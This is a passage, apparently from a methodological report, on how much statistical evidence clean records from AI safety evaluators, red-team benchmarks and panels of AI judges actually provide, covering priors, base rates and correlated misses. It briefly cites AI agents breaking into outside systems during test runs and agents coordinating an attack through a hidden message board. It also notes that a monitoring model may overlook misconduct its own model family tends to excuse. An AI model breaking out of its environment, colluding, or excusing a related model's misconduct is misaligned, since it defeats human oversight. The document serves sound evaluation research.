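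The same calculation works for false alarms. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports testing an AI evaluation procedure on 20 components in which it should have admitted no stable signal. It admitted none, which put the upper limit on its rate of false admissions at 13.9%. That was below the 20% the researchers had chosen in advance as tolerable, though they did not claim that the procedure never makes this error. Counting each component separately under each test condition gives 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%, but cases from the same component are unlikely to be independent, so 13.9% is the safer figure.

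Even a low false-alarm rate matters when an evaluator flags a problem for the first time after many negative results. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a test for a disorder that affects perhaps 1 in 250,000 newborns. About 13,000 babies had tested negative when Casey, the daughter of one of the three researchers, tested positive. The probability that she had the disorder was 100% if the test never raised false alarms, but 1.7% if it raised them at the highest rate compatible with the rule of three. The researchers estimated 5.3%, using a prior based on their understanding of the test and on conversations with its developers, and Casey turned out to be healthy.

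An AI evaluator that raises its first flag after 40 passes likewise has an uncertain false-alarm rate. Suppose 2% of the systems it evaluates are flawed and it flags 90% of those. The flag must be right if the false-alarm rate is zero, but has only a 20% chance of being right if the rate is 7.2%. The developer should investigate, but nobody should credit the evaluator with finding a flaw until the investigation is over.

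### How many flawed systems it takes

The rule of three can also put an upper bound on an evaluator's miss rate, if only flawed systems count as trials. If the detection rate were 90% or lower, the chance of catching k flawed systems in a row would be at most 0.9ᵏ, which is 5.2% for 28 systems and 4.7% for 29. So an evaluator has to catch 29 out of 29 flawed systems before an observer can be 95% confident that its detection rate is above 90%.

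Quality engineers decide how many items from a production line to test with the formula n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where n is the number of items, C the confidence and R the reliability. Jose (2023) gives this formula and calculates that 59 items without a failure are enough for 95% confidence in 95% reliability. Srivastava (2026) applies the same reasoning to failure rates in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise AI systems. If the trials are independent, ruling out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 trials without a failure. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299, and above 0.1% takes 2,995.

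At a base rate of 2%, an evaluator has to examine 1,450 systems on average to encounter 29 flawed ones. Medical researchers make the same adjustment when planning studies. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* presents Buderer's formula, which divides the number of patients with the disease that a study needs by the prevalence to get the total sample size. By this formula, estimating a detection rate of about 90% to within 5 percentage points requires 138 flawed systems, which means examining about 6,900 systems at a 2% base rate.

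The figure of 29 also holds only if every miss comes to light. If only half do, verification bias makes a 90% detection rate look like 94.7%, and reaching the same confidence takes 56 confirmed flags with no known miss. That means examining about 2,950 systems.

Even an evaluator with a 95% detection rate has only a 23% chance of catching 29 out of 29. If the observer allows one miss, the evaluator must catch 45 out of 46.

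### What a clean benchmark is worth

The detection rate also depends on how often a flaw shows itself. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 in 100 dangerous requests is much easier to catch than one that does so once in 10,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a test with no harmful answers can show at different rates. (Red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its flaws.)

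If the model gives a harmful answer with probability p to each of n independent prompts, the probability that it gives none in the whole test is (1 − p)ⁿ. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability. An evaluator that flags a model after one harmful answer has this chance of missing the model, and its detection rate is 100% minus that chance. The table shows the result for AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts.

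| Rate of harmful answers | False certification | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 40.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 5.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

An evaluator that relies on AdvBench may be excellent at finding common failures but almost useless for finding rare ones. A long record of finding common failures would therefore be poor evidence that it can find rare ones.

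Kaur also calculated how far a test with no failures should shift the odds between a given rate of harm and half that rate. With 520 prompts, such a result is 0.77 times as likely at a rate of 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 2,000, which is weak evidence for the lower rate. Shifting the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts when the higher rate is 1 in 100, but 46,049 when it is 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight test suites in the study had 2,100 prompts.

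A clean test can be stronger evidence than one harmful answer, but for rare harms it is much weaker. At a rate of 1 in 100, Kaur finds that 520 clean prompts provide 1.4 times as much evidence, measured in bits, as a test with a single harmful answer. Both results favour the safer model, because a model with the higher rate would give about five harmful answers on average. At 1 in 100,000, one harmful answer does count against the model. It nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean test lowers them by only about 0.3%.

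These results assume that the prompts are independent and that the rule for scoring answers is fixed. The claim that some harms are too rare to certify against also assumes a limit of 100,000 trials. Kaur took the rates of harm from published estimates or assumed them. A test without failures gives an upper bound on the rate of harm in actual use only if the test prompts resemble what users will ask.

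Skilled attackers can get more information from fewer attempts. Kaur describes a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails against a model, the odds that the model is dangerous drop by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a failure would lower those odds by a factor of only 1.5. The value of a pass therefore depends on the campaign's detection and false-alarm rates, which the pass alone doesn't show. Kaur recommends measuring the detection rate on a model known to have the dangerous ability, which few published evaluations report doing.

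### The cost of auditing rare errors

Wang (2026) found a related obstacle when studying calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The results in *The Verification Tax* are about calibration error, not detection rates, but they matter for evaluators that attach probabilities to their verdicts.

Suppose a model is wrong with probability ε and an auditor has m examples with known correct answers. In Wang's analysis, the auditor can detect miscalibration as large as the error rate only when m × ε is at least about 1, which means expecting to see roughly one error. The 40 systems with a 2% base rate are a similar case, since about 0.8 of them would be expected to be flawed, although Wang's theorem doesn't cover them.

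Measuring the size of the miscalibration takes many more examples. If the auditor doesn't choose the examples, the error in the estimate shrinks in proportion to (Lε/m)^(1/3), where ε is the model's error rate, m is the number of examples, and L limits how abruptly the calibration gap can change as the model's confidence changes. With L = 1 and constant factors ignored, getting the estimate's error down to the model's error rate takes 10,000 examples for a model that is wrong 1% of the time and a million for one that is wrong 0.1% of the time. If the auditor can choose which confidence levels to examine, the numbers fall to 100 and 1,000.

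Wang concludes that better models are harder to audit, which is true if the auditor needs more precision as errors become rarer. If the required precision stays fixed, Wang's formula gives a smaller number of examples for a better model. The analysis also depends on the calibration gap changing smoothly, and Wang's upper and lower bounds differ by a logarithmic factor.

All of this requires knowing the correct answers. Two models can give the same answers with the same confidence when only one is well calibrated, and someone who doesn't know which answers are right cannot tell them apart. Wang extends this result to AI judges that see only a model's inputs and outputs. It is a worst-case result, so a judge that knows the subject may still do well on ordinary questions. But an AI judge's approval of an evaluator's 40 passes can't replace finding out whether any of the 40 systems was flawed.

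## Choose a base rate and a prior, and test how much they matter

A real assessor has to replace the invented 2% base rate with an estimate. The estimate can draw on searches of past logs, confirmed flags, counts of known incidents, and the records of similar systems. All four sources have biases, so the result will be a range.

### Where a base rate can come from

A search of past logs can find failures that nobody noticed at the time, but the rate depends heavily on what the assessor divides by. Anthropic's first review found one break-in per 47,000 test runs. Its wider search found one per 120 million transcripts, or one per 2.3 million transcripts with signs of internet access. The highest of these rates is about 2,500 times the lowest, although the incidents are nearly the same. The assessor should count only runs in which the failure could have happened, which rules out dividing by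 all the transcripts in the wider search.

Log searches also give a rate per run, while most verdicts are about a whole model. A model that breaks into an outside system once in 47,000 runs on average has an 88% chance of doing so at least once in 100,000 runs. The base rate among models can therefore be high even when the rate per run is tiny. A search will miss failures it wasn't designed to recognise, so the rate it gives will be too low.

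Confirmed flags give a lower limit on the base rate. If an evaluator examined 1,000 systems and reviewers confirmed 16 of its flags, at least 1.6% of the systems were flawed. To estimate the base rate itself, the assessor divides 1.6% by the detection rate, which gives 2% if the evaluator catches 80% of flaws and 4% if it catches 40%. But the detection rate is what the assessor is trying to find out, so they have to estimate it another way, such as by testing the evaluator on planted flaws.

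Published findings are harder to use. The Belfer Center's study counted about 0.4 significant findings per report, but one report can contain several findings and several reports can concern the same model.

Incident counts need a denominator too. We can't turn the 80 incidents that California's attorney general alleged against OpenAI into a rate until we know how many systems or runs they came from. Even then, the count leaves out flaws that evaluators caught and flaws they missed that never surfaced. If evaluators catch 80% of flawed systems and a quarter of the rest surface, only one flawed system in 20 becomes a known failure. Incident counts can also rise just because more people are looking.

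*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), a study of self-driving cars, suggests asking what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of safety faults after extensive use, then lowering that fraction somewhat to allow for doubts about the data. Few AI models stay in use unchanged for long enough to provide a good estimate.

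### A new model may not belong with the old ones

Any rate taken from past systems depends on which ones the assessor counts as similar, a difficulty called the reference-class problem. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained that a forecast for safety-critical software can go wrong because there were too few earlier products, or because the new product differs from them in some important way. Collecting more data on the earlier products helps only with the first problem. They knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software products. They asked, for example, whether building an automatic landing system for an aircraft is similar to building a system that carries out the pilot's commands electronically.

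A narrower class of past systems resembles the new system more closely but contains less data. Suppose that four of a developer's last 100 systems tended to break out of their test environments, a base rate of 4%. If 80 of the 100 could only answer questions and so had no means of breaking out, the rate among the other 20 is 20%. If two of the five most recent systems tended to break out, the rate among those is 40%, but it rests on five cases.

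*A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* (Littlewood and Wright, 1995) treats two products as similar enough to go in one class if an assessor, before seeing either in operation, does not expect one to be more reliable than the other. By this test, an assessor who expects a new agent to cause more break-ins than last year's chatbot should not pool the two systems' records.

Sometimes no reference class is narrow enough, because a new model may fail in a way that no earlier model could. The historical rate for that failure is then zero. For example, records of chatbots would not have helped an assessor predict that hundreds of agents would organise an attack through a hidden message board. The assessor has to add an allowance for new kinds of failure. The size of that allowance is a guess, so the assessor should repeat the calculation with several values.

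### How much the prior decides

The assessor also needs a prior for q, the chance that a system the evaluator examines becomes a known miss. One assessor might start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of q from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n systems without a known miss, the average value of q is then 1/(n + 2). For the evaluator with 40 systems and no known misses, that is 1/42, or about 2.4%.

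Another assessor puts half the prior weight on q being exactly zero and spreads the rest evenly. A clean record is certain if q is zero and has an average probability of 1/41 otherwise. The probability that q is zero is therefore

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/41) = 41/42, or about 98%.

Although both assessors saw the same 40 systems, the one with the uniform prior gives that possibility no weight and remains sure that a known miss will happen eventually.

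Littlewood and Strigini found that a clean record supports only modest predictions unless the prior is strong. They considered software that has run for a time t₀ without failing. With a flat prior on its failure rate, the probability that it survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50:50 chance of another 1,000. An even chance of running for a billion hours without a failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing first. The evaluator's record gives almost the same result with the uniform prior on q, since the chance that the next 40 systems also produce no known miss is 41/81, or 51%.

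A stronger prior gives a more favorable forecast, but mostly because the assessor already believed the software was reliable. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the software had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their two examples, the observer already put that chance at 46% or 49.9%.

Singpurwalla and Lai (2020), in *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation*, asked which priors allow an observer to become certain that a product will never fail. If the prior treats every possible number of successes in N trials as equally likely, then after n successes in n trials, the chance that all N succeed is (n + 1)/(N + 1). For example, if the first 40 of 1,000 systems are clean, the chance that all 1,000 are clean is about 4%. With the same 40 clean systems,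 that chance approaches zero as the total grows.

The statisticians Harold Jeffreys and José-Miguel Bernardo avoided this result by putting extra prior weight on constant success. Jeffreys also put extra weight on constant failure. If the extra weight is half of the total, 40 successes raise the probability of constant success, however many trials follow, to 95% with Jeffreys' prior and 98% with Bernardo's. If the extra weight on constant success is only 1%, the same record raises that probability to 29%. Singpurwalla and Lai defend such priors when they reflect an honest opinion, but accept that an opponent could challenge them.

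### Fewer known misses need not mean more detection

Giving half the prior weight to q = 0 is hard to defend for an evaluator of frontier AI. Since q = π(1 − d)s, it is zero only if one of those factors is exactly zero. Even an evaluator that approves every system has q = 0 if all the systems it receives are sound.

Another problem with the uniform prior is that it looks neutral about q but amounts to assuming that flaws are common and visible. If 2% of systems are flawed and half of misses surface, q cannot exceed 1%, even if the evaluator passes every system. The uniform prior puts 99% of its weight on values above 1%. After 40 clean systems, 66% of the weight is still above 1%, and the average is 2.4%, more than twice the rate for an evaluator that passes everything.

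It is better to put the prior on the detection rate. If every detection rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at first, the average is 50%. With the same base rate and surfacing probability, 40 systems without a known failure raise that average to 53% if the assessor doesn't know how many systems the evaluator flagged.

### State only the beliefs that evidence supports

Few assessors can defend a complete prior, which gives a probability to every possible value. Zhao and colleagues warn that choosing a curve for mathematical convenience adds assumptions that the assessor can't justify and that can determine the result when failures are rare or absent. Their alternative is conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states a few beliefs that evidence supports. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result for the claim.

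Suppose the assessor can defend a single belief, that there is an 80% chance that q is at most 0.5%. The claim to support is that q is at most 1%. The calculation has three steps:

1. Put the favourable 80% at exactly 0.5%. This is the highest miss rate the belief allows, so it makes a clean record as unlikely as possible. The chance of 40 systems without a known miss is 0.995⁴⁰, or 81.8%.
2. Put the other 20% just above 1%. The claim is then false, but only barely, which makes a clean record as likely as it can be for an evaluator that fails the claim. The chance is 0.99⁴⁰, or 66.9%.
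3. Apply Bayes' rule: (0.8 × 0.818) / (0.8 × 0.818 + 0.2 × 0.669) = 83%.

The record raises the assessor's confidence from 80% to at least 83%. The same method gives at least 96% confidence in the weaker claim that q is at most 5%. It gives no support for the stricter claim that q is at most 0.4%, however long the record is, because the assessor never stated a belief about values below 0.5%.

The worst prior depends on the claim and the evidence, so Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, call the method's conservatism relative. An assessor has to work out the worst prior again for each claim, because reusing one from another claim can make the assessment too optimistic, as Zhao and colleagues showed with examples.

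### Can earlier verdicts earn credit for the next one?

Software companies often argue that a new product deserves trust because their earlier ones worked. Littlewood and Strigini gave a formula for this argument. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and the observer began with no opinion about the method, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After three successes, that is 80%.

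Littlewood and Wright also accounted for uncertainty about how reliable the earlier products were. In their model, each product has its own failure probability, drawn from a distribution shared by all products in the same family. The observer doesn't know that distribution but learns about it from each product's record, and uses what they have learned to predict how the next product will do.

They applied the model to three earlier products that had each handled 10 million demands without failing. With their vaguer priors, the chance that a fourth product would do the same was about 75%. If the fourth product had already handled 10 million demands without failing, its chance of handling 10 million more was above 90% in every case they tried. In one of those cases, including the records of the three earlier products raised that chance from 96% to 99%.

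The number of products can matter more than how long each has run. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) combined the model with worst-case priors. In a simplified example, an assessor began with a 5% doubt that at least 90% of a process's products were faultless. If ten products each handled 10,000 demands without failure, the doubt fell to 2.1%, and raising the number to a million demands each made almost no further difference. If fifty products each handled 10,000 demands without failure, the doubt fell to 0.05%.

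The model doesn't transfer directly to an evaluator with 40 passes. A software team's successful products reflect on the team because it built them, but an evaluator doesn't build the systems it passes, so the developer's care may fully explain why they work well. The model can help predict how the next system from the same developer will behave if the same evaluator passes it, but it can't separate the evaluator's contribution from the developer's.

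The model fits better if each "product" is a kind of flaw and each "demand" is a system that has that flaw. For instance, an evaluator may be good at detecting deception and poor at detecting a tendency to hack. Its detection rates for several kinds of flaw provide some evidence about its rate for a new kind, as long as the assessor has no reason to expect the new kind to be harder to find. If the lesson about numbers also carries over, catching a few flaws of each of many kinds is better evidence about a new kind than catching hundreds of one kind. This version requires systems known to be flawed, so it can't use unchecked passes.

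An evaluator's past record can also count for less after it replaces its staff or its tests. Zhao and colleagues studied the equivalent problem for a new version of a self-driving car. The old version had driven 69 million miles without a fatality, which, given their prior beliefs, was enough for 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The table shows how many fatality-free miles the new version would need for the same confidence.

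| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the researchers are 80% confident that the new version is as safe as the old one, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. They explain that they began with 90% confidence that the old version was about 100 times safer than a human driver, but could base their initial confidence in the new version only on its comparison with the old one. An assessor who is only fairly sure that an evaluator's new methods are as good as its old ones should likewise expect to need a lot of new evidence.

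### Do worst-case priors make all evidence look weak?

A critic could object that conservative Bayesian inference gives a clean record little weight because it selects the prior that makes the record the weakest evidence. That prior puts all its probability on a few isolated values, and Salako and Muhammad accept that it doesn't represent what the assessor believes. Under this method, favorable evidence can even increase doubt. In the 2018 study, Zhao and colleagues tried a version in which the assessor stated only one belief about each of two unknowns, and ten flawless products raised the doubt from 5% to 5.7%.

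In the self-driving study, the researchers reply that their cautious method doesn't always give pessimistic results. A standard statistical test would need 275 million fatality-free miles to show, with 95% confidence, that a car was as safe as human drivers. Their method needed only 69 million if the assessor began with 90% confidence that the car was about 100 times safer than human drivers, but 476 million if that confidence was 10%. They add that a disappointing result shows which evidence is missing. The saving in miles is real only if the 90% confidence is justified, and the assessor still has to show that it is.

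A better answer to the critic is to calculate the most favourable result as well. Salako and Muhammad describe this as robust Bayesian analysis, in which the gap between the best and worst results shows how much the prior matters. Suppose the assessor gives a 50% chance that the evaluator detects at least 80% of flaws, and again assumes a 2% base rate and a 50% surfacing probability. After 40 systems without a known failure, every prior consistent with that belief puts the chance between 50% and 60%. The least favourable prior puts all the weight close to a detection rate of 80%, where evaluators just above and just below the threshold would be expected to have almost the same record. The most favourable prior splits the weight between an evaluator that detects every flaw and one that detects none.

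So the assessor learns little from this record even with the most generous prior, because the evidence itself is weak. If the assessor learns that the evaluator raised no flags, the range becomes 40% to 50%. The objection is stronger when the best and worst results are far apart. In that case, the assessor should look for evidence to support another belief, which is how the 2018 study got good news to change its model's estimates.

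### A sensitivity table to copy

The table shows the probability that an evaluator is competent, given 40 systems without a known failure, for different base rates, surfacing probabilities and priors. It assumes that the evaluator either detects 90% of flaws or is a rubber stamp, and that it raises no false alarms. The first number in each pair applies if the assessor doesn't know how many systems the evaluator flagged, and the second applies if the assessor knows it flagged none.

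To use other numbers, multiply the prior odds by

[(1 − π(1 − d)s) / (1 − πs)]ⁿ

if flags are unknown. If there were none, replace the top line, 1 − π(1 − d)s, with 1 − π + π(1 − d)(1 − s).

The assessor should mark the rows that are consistent with the evidence on base rates and check whether the decision would be the same in all of them. The choice of row matters only if the decision would differ, in which case the assessor should next investigate the assumption that changes it. The assessor should interpret the low second numbers at a 10% base rate cautiously, because 40 systems without a flag also suggest that the base rate is lower than 10%.

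| Base rate | Surfacing probability | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 20% / 19% | 50% / 49% | 80% / 79% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 20% / 20% | 50% / 50% | 80% / 80% |
| 2% | 10% | 21% / 11% | 52% / 34% | 81% / 68% |
| 2% | 50% | 26% / 15% | 59% / 41% | 85% / 74% |
| 10% | 10% | 26% / 1% | 59% / 3% | 85% / 12% |
| 10% | 50% | 61% / 3% | 86% / 13% | 96% / 36% |

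## Check whether verdicts and evaluators are independent of one another

The calculations so far treat each verdict as independent evidence. But 40 passes may provide much less evidence than that if many of them concern similar systems, and five auditors who agree may be little better than one if they all make the same mistakes. An auditor with no financial tie to a developer may still not be independent in this statistical sense, because the auditor can overlook the same things the developer's staff overlooked.

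### Several versions of one model

Suppose the evaluator's 40 systems are 8 model families with 5 versions each. Versions of a model usually share much of their training, so if one has a hidden flaw, the others may well have it too. If the evaluator's method can't detect the flaw in one version, it probably can't detect it in the others, so using that method on all five partly repeats the same test.

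The effective number is the number of independent verdicts that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. If every pair among n verdicts has the same correlation ρ, survey statisticians calculate it as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between outcomes, meaning whether each system becomes a known miss. It is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If ρ is 0.8 within each family, five versions count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.19, independent verdicts. If the eight families are unrelated, the 40 verdicts count as 8 × 1.19, or about 9.5.

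Examining more versions of the same models would hardly help. As n grows, the effective number per family approaches 1/ρ, or 1.25, so the total for the eight families can never exceed 10. One version of a ninth family would add more than any number of new versions of the first eight.

The families may not be unrelated either, since the evaluator uses one method on all of them. The table shows how much this matters.

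| Correlation within a family | Correlation between families | Effective number of 40 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 13.3 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 5.2 |

The assessor can't determine from a clean record which row is right, because every outcome in it is the same. The assessor has to try several values, as with the base rate.

With 40 independent systems, a 2% base rate and a 50% surfacing probability, a record without known failures favours a competent evaluator over a rubber stamp by 1.44 to 1. With 9.5 independent systems, the ratio falls to 1.09. An observer who starts at even odds would then put the probability that the evaluator is competent at 52% instead of 59%. The upper limit on the rate of known failures rises from 7.2% to about 27%.

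These figures are approximate because the formula matches the variance of an average rather than the chance of a clean record. Suppose instead that each family has an 80% chance that its five versions all have the same outcome and a 20% chance that their outcomes are independent. The correlation is still 0.8, but the ratio is 1.14.

### Doubting independence

An assessor is unlikely to know whether outcomes are independent at all. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, worked out what that doubt does to claims about software that passes every test. In their model, x is the probability that the software fails a test, and λ is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. Tests are independent if λ equals x, and failures come in clusters if λ is larger. The chance of n tests without a failure is

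(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ is 1, the second factor is 1 for every n. Software that fails a tenth of the time then has a 90% chance of a clean record, however many tests it takes. This could happen if all the tests were easy, or if whoever checked the results couldn't see the failures.

Salako and Zhao combined this model with the worst-case priors of conservative Bayesian inference. In one of their examples, software passed 100,000 tests. An assessor who assumed independence could be 99% confident that the software fails at most 4.7 times in 100,000. When the assessor gave clustering a 0.35% probability, the limit rose to one failure in ten.

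If the assessor keeps giving clustering some weight, confidence in the software rises and then falls as clean tests accumulate, unless the software might have no faults at all. If an assessor starts out 70% confident that it has none, and gives clustering a 5% probability, their confidence in the software levels off at about 93%. This exception fits a simple safety system for a nuclear reactor better than an evaluator of frontier AI, who can hardly claim to catch every flaw.

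A simplified calculation shows the same effect for evaluators. Suppose there is a 5% chance that misses never surface, perhaps because nobody is looking, and a 95% chance that half of them do. All the outcomes then depend partly on whether misses can surface at all. The table compares the competent evaluator, which detects 90% of flaws, with the rubber stamp. It assumes a 2% base rate and an unknown number of flags.

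| Systems without a known failure | Ratio if half of misses surface | Ratio with a 5% chance that none do |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| 255 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 500 | 92 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 8,500 | 8 |
| 2,000 | About 70 million | 3.6 |

The ratio in the last column peaks at about 11. Even the competent evaluator has one known miss per 1,000 systems on average, so a clean record much longer than that mainly suggests that misses aren't being discovered.

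One known miss rules that explanation out. A record of 1,000 systems with exactly one miss favours the competent evaluator by about 840 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 for the clean record. Salako and Zhao explain the benefit of a few early failures in the same way. If tests were perfectly correlated, the software would have failed either all of them or none, so a failure followed by a long run of successes shows that the successes are evidence of reliability.

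But that requires a long record. In a record of 40 systems, one known miss gives a ratio of 0.14, which counts heavily against the evaluator. Salako and Zhao also found that consecutive failures require more subsequent testing than isolated ones, and that even isolated failures can't help an assessor who began with more confidence in clustering than in the software.

Today's evaluators have such short records that this kind of doubt matters less than the grouping into families. The companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), found that confidence was almost the same with and without the assumption of independence at first, and differed only as clean tests accumulated.

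### Two evaluators can miss the same flaw

An observer who can't learn enough from one evaluator might ask for a second opinion. If two evaluators each miss 10% of flaws and their misses are independent, both miss the same flaw 1% of the time. If their misses are correlated, the chance that both miss it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their individual miss rates. With a correlation of 0.4, this is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09, or 4.6%. The second evaluator still removes about half of the misses, but the observer who assumed independence expected it to remove nine in ten. When the first evaluator misses a flaw, the second has a 46% chance of missing it as well.

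In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply this reasoning to AI agents that audit other AI agents. They attribute shared misses to shared components, such as the underlying model, training data, tools and safeguards. For example, a hidden instruction that deceives one agent tends to deceive an auditing agent built on the same model. They recommend scoring an auditor's independence by how much it shares with the system it audits, and capping the score if either side won't disclose its components, because independence can't be assumed when the components are unknown.

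For example, Claude reviewed the transcripts of Claude models in Anthropic's search of its old test runs, so both the original monitoring and the review could have missed any kind of misconduct that Claude tends to excuse.

### How many votes a panel of AI judges is worth

Researchers have measured correlated errors directly in AI judges, models that assess the output of other models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

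The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and they were wrong on about 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

Choosing models from different companies made little difference. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it to 1.9. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority vote on another.

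Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a weaker correlation, 0.21, among ten judges made up of five small open-weight models, each used with two prompts. The judges chose the better response in each of 1,133 pairs, and together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The difference from Kohli's figure may come from the task as well as the models.

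More capable judges made fewer errors, but their errors were more correlated. On 400 of these pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The error correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Combining six frontier judges with five open-weight ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the combined panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. An assessor therefore shouldn't replace a good evaluator with a poor one just because it makes different mistakes.

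A low average correlation between votes can also hide a group of judges who fail together, as it did when Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct answers on up to 20% of another set of pairs. They chose pairs where judges prone to favour a response's position had backed the wrong answer. The majority vote became less reliable, yet the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the apparent effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

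These results do not show that nine human auditors are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The judges in both studies chose quickly between fixed answers, while an auditor may spend weeks deciding what to test. Both studies also counted every kind of error, whereas someone assessing safety evaluators mainly needs to know how often they miss the same flaws. Kohli estimated that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, but based this on random draws from a crowd's pooled labels, not on observing auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the step from judging text to auditing systems "indicative, not established".

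Human auditors could be more independent than the AI judges because they differ in training and experience, or less independent if they all work from the same transcripts, have the same limited access and use the same AI model to read the results. Hossain and colleagues warn against applying their figures even to other AI judges or other tasks. The same formulas can be used elsewhere, but someone has to measure the correlation again each time.

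### Hard flaws and blind spots

Two evaluators can make the same mistakes even if they share nothing. Software engineers learned this when they tried to make programs safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

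Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) explain in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* that separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same inputs, mainly because some inputs are harder to handle than others. They add that research had found no simple way to set an upper limit on the correlation between the teams' mistakes.

The same thing can happen with safety flaws. Suppose one flaw in ten is hard to find, and two evaluators who have never met each miss 67% of the hard flaws and 3.7% of the others. Each misses 10% overall, but both miss the same flaw 4.6% of the time, so their misses have a correlation of 0.4.

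A shared blind spot can produce the same miss rates. Suppose that all evaluators use a method that can't detect 4.3% of flaws, and that each independently misses 6% of the rest. Again, each evaluator misses 10% and two together miss 4.6%. The two situations produce different miss rates only when the observer adds more evaluators.

| Evaluators | Missed by all if independent | Missed by all if some flaws are hard | Missed by all if there is a blind spot |
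|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| 10 | Almost none | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Hiring more evaluators helps if flaws are merely hard to find, but wastes money if all the evaluators share the same blind spot. The correlation between two evaluators isn't enough to distinguish these situations. Someone has to look at the flaws both missed and ask whether a third evaluator with the same methods could have found them. If not, the next evaluator should use a different method, even if that evaluator is less accurate overall.

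Kohli's results suggest that difficulty does not fully explain why a panel of AI judges is less accurate than independent judges would be. Sorting the sentence pairs into three levels of difficulty, based on how much people disagreed about them, explained only 6.8% of the gap in accuracy, and using ten levels explained 13.5%. Difficulty may account for more than that, because disagreement among people is an imperfect measure of what is hard for models.

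### When everybody agrees

Unanimous agreement can be a warning that the same problem has affected every opinion. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with police line-ups. In its example, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. One line-up in 100 is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and in those line-ups witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt.

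Suppose the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent beforehand. The probability of guilt peaks at 94% after three witnesses have all picked the suspect. It falls to 92% after a fourth identification and to 52% after 13. Witnesses at a fair line-up often fail to recognise even a guilty person, so 13 identifications in a row are much more likely if the line-up is biased.

Evaluators can also share a fault. For example, a developer might accidentally give them all the wrong version of a model. Suppose 2% of systems are flawed, and each evaluator misses 10% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound systems. Suppose also there is a 1% chance that a shared fault makes every evaluator pass the system, flawed or not.

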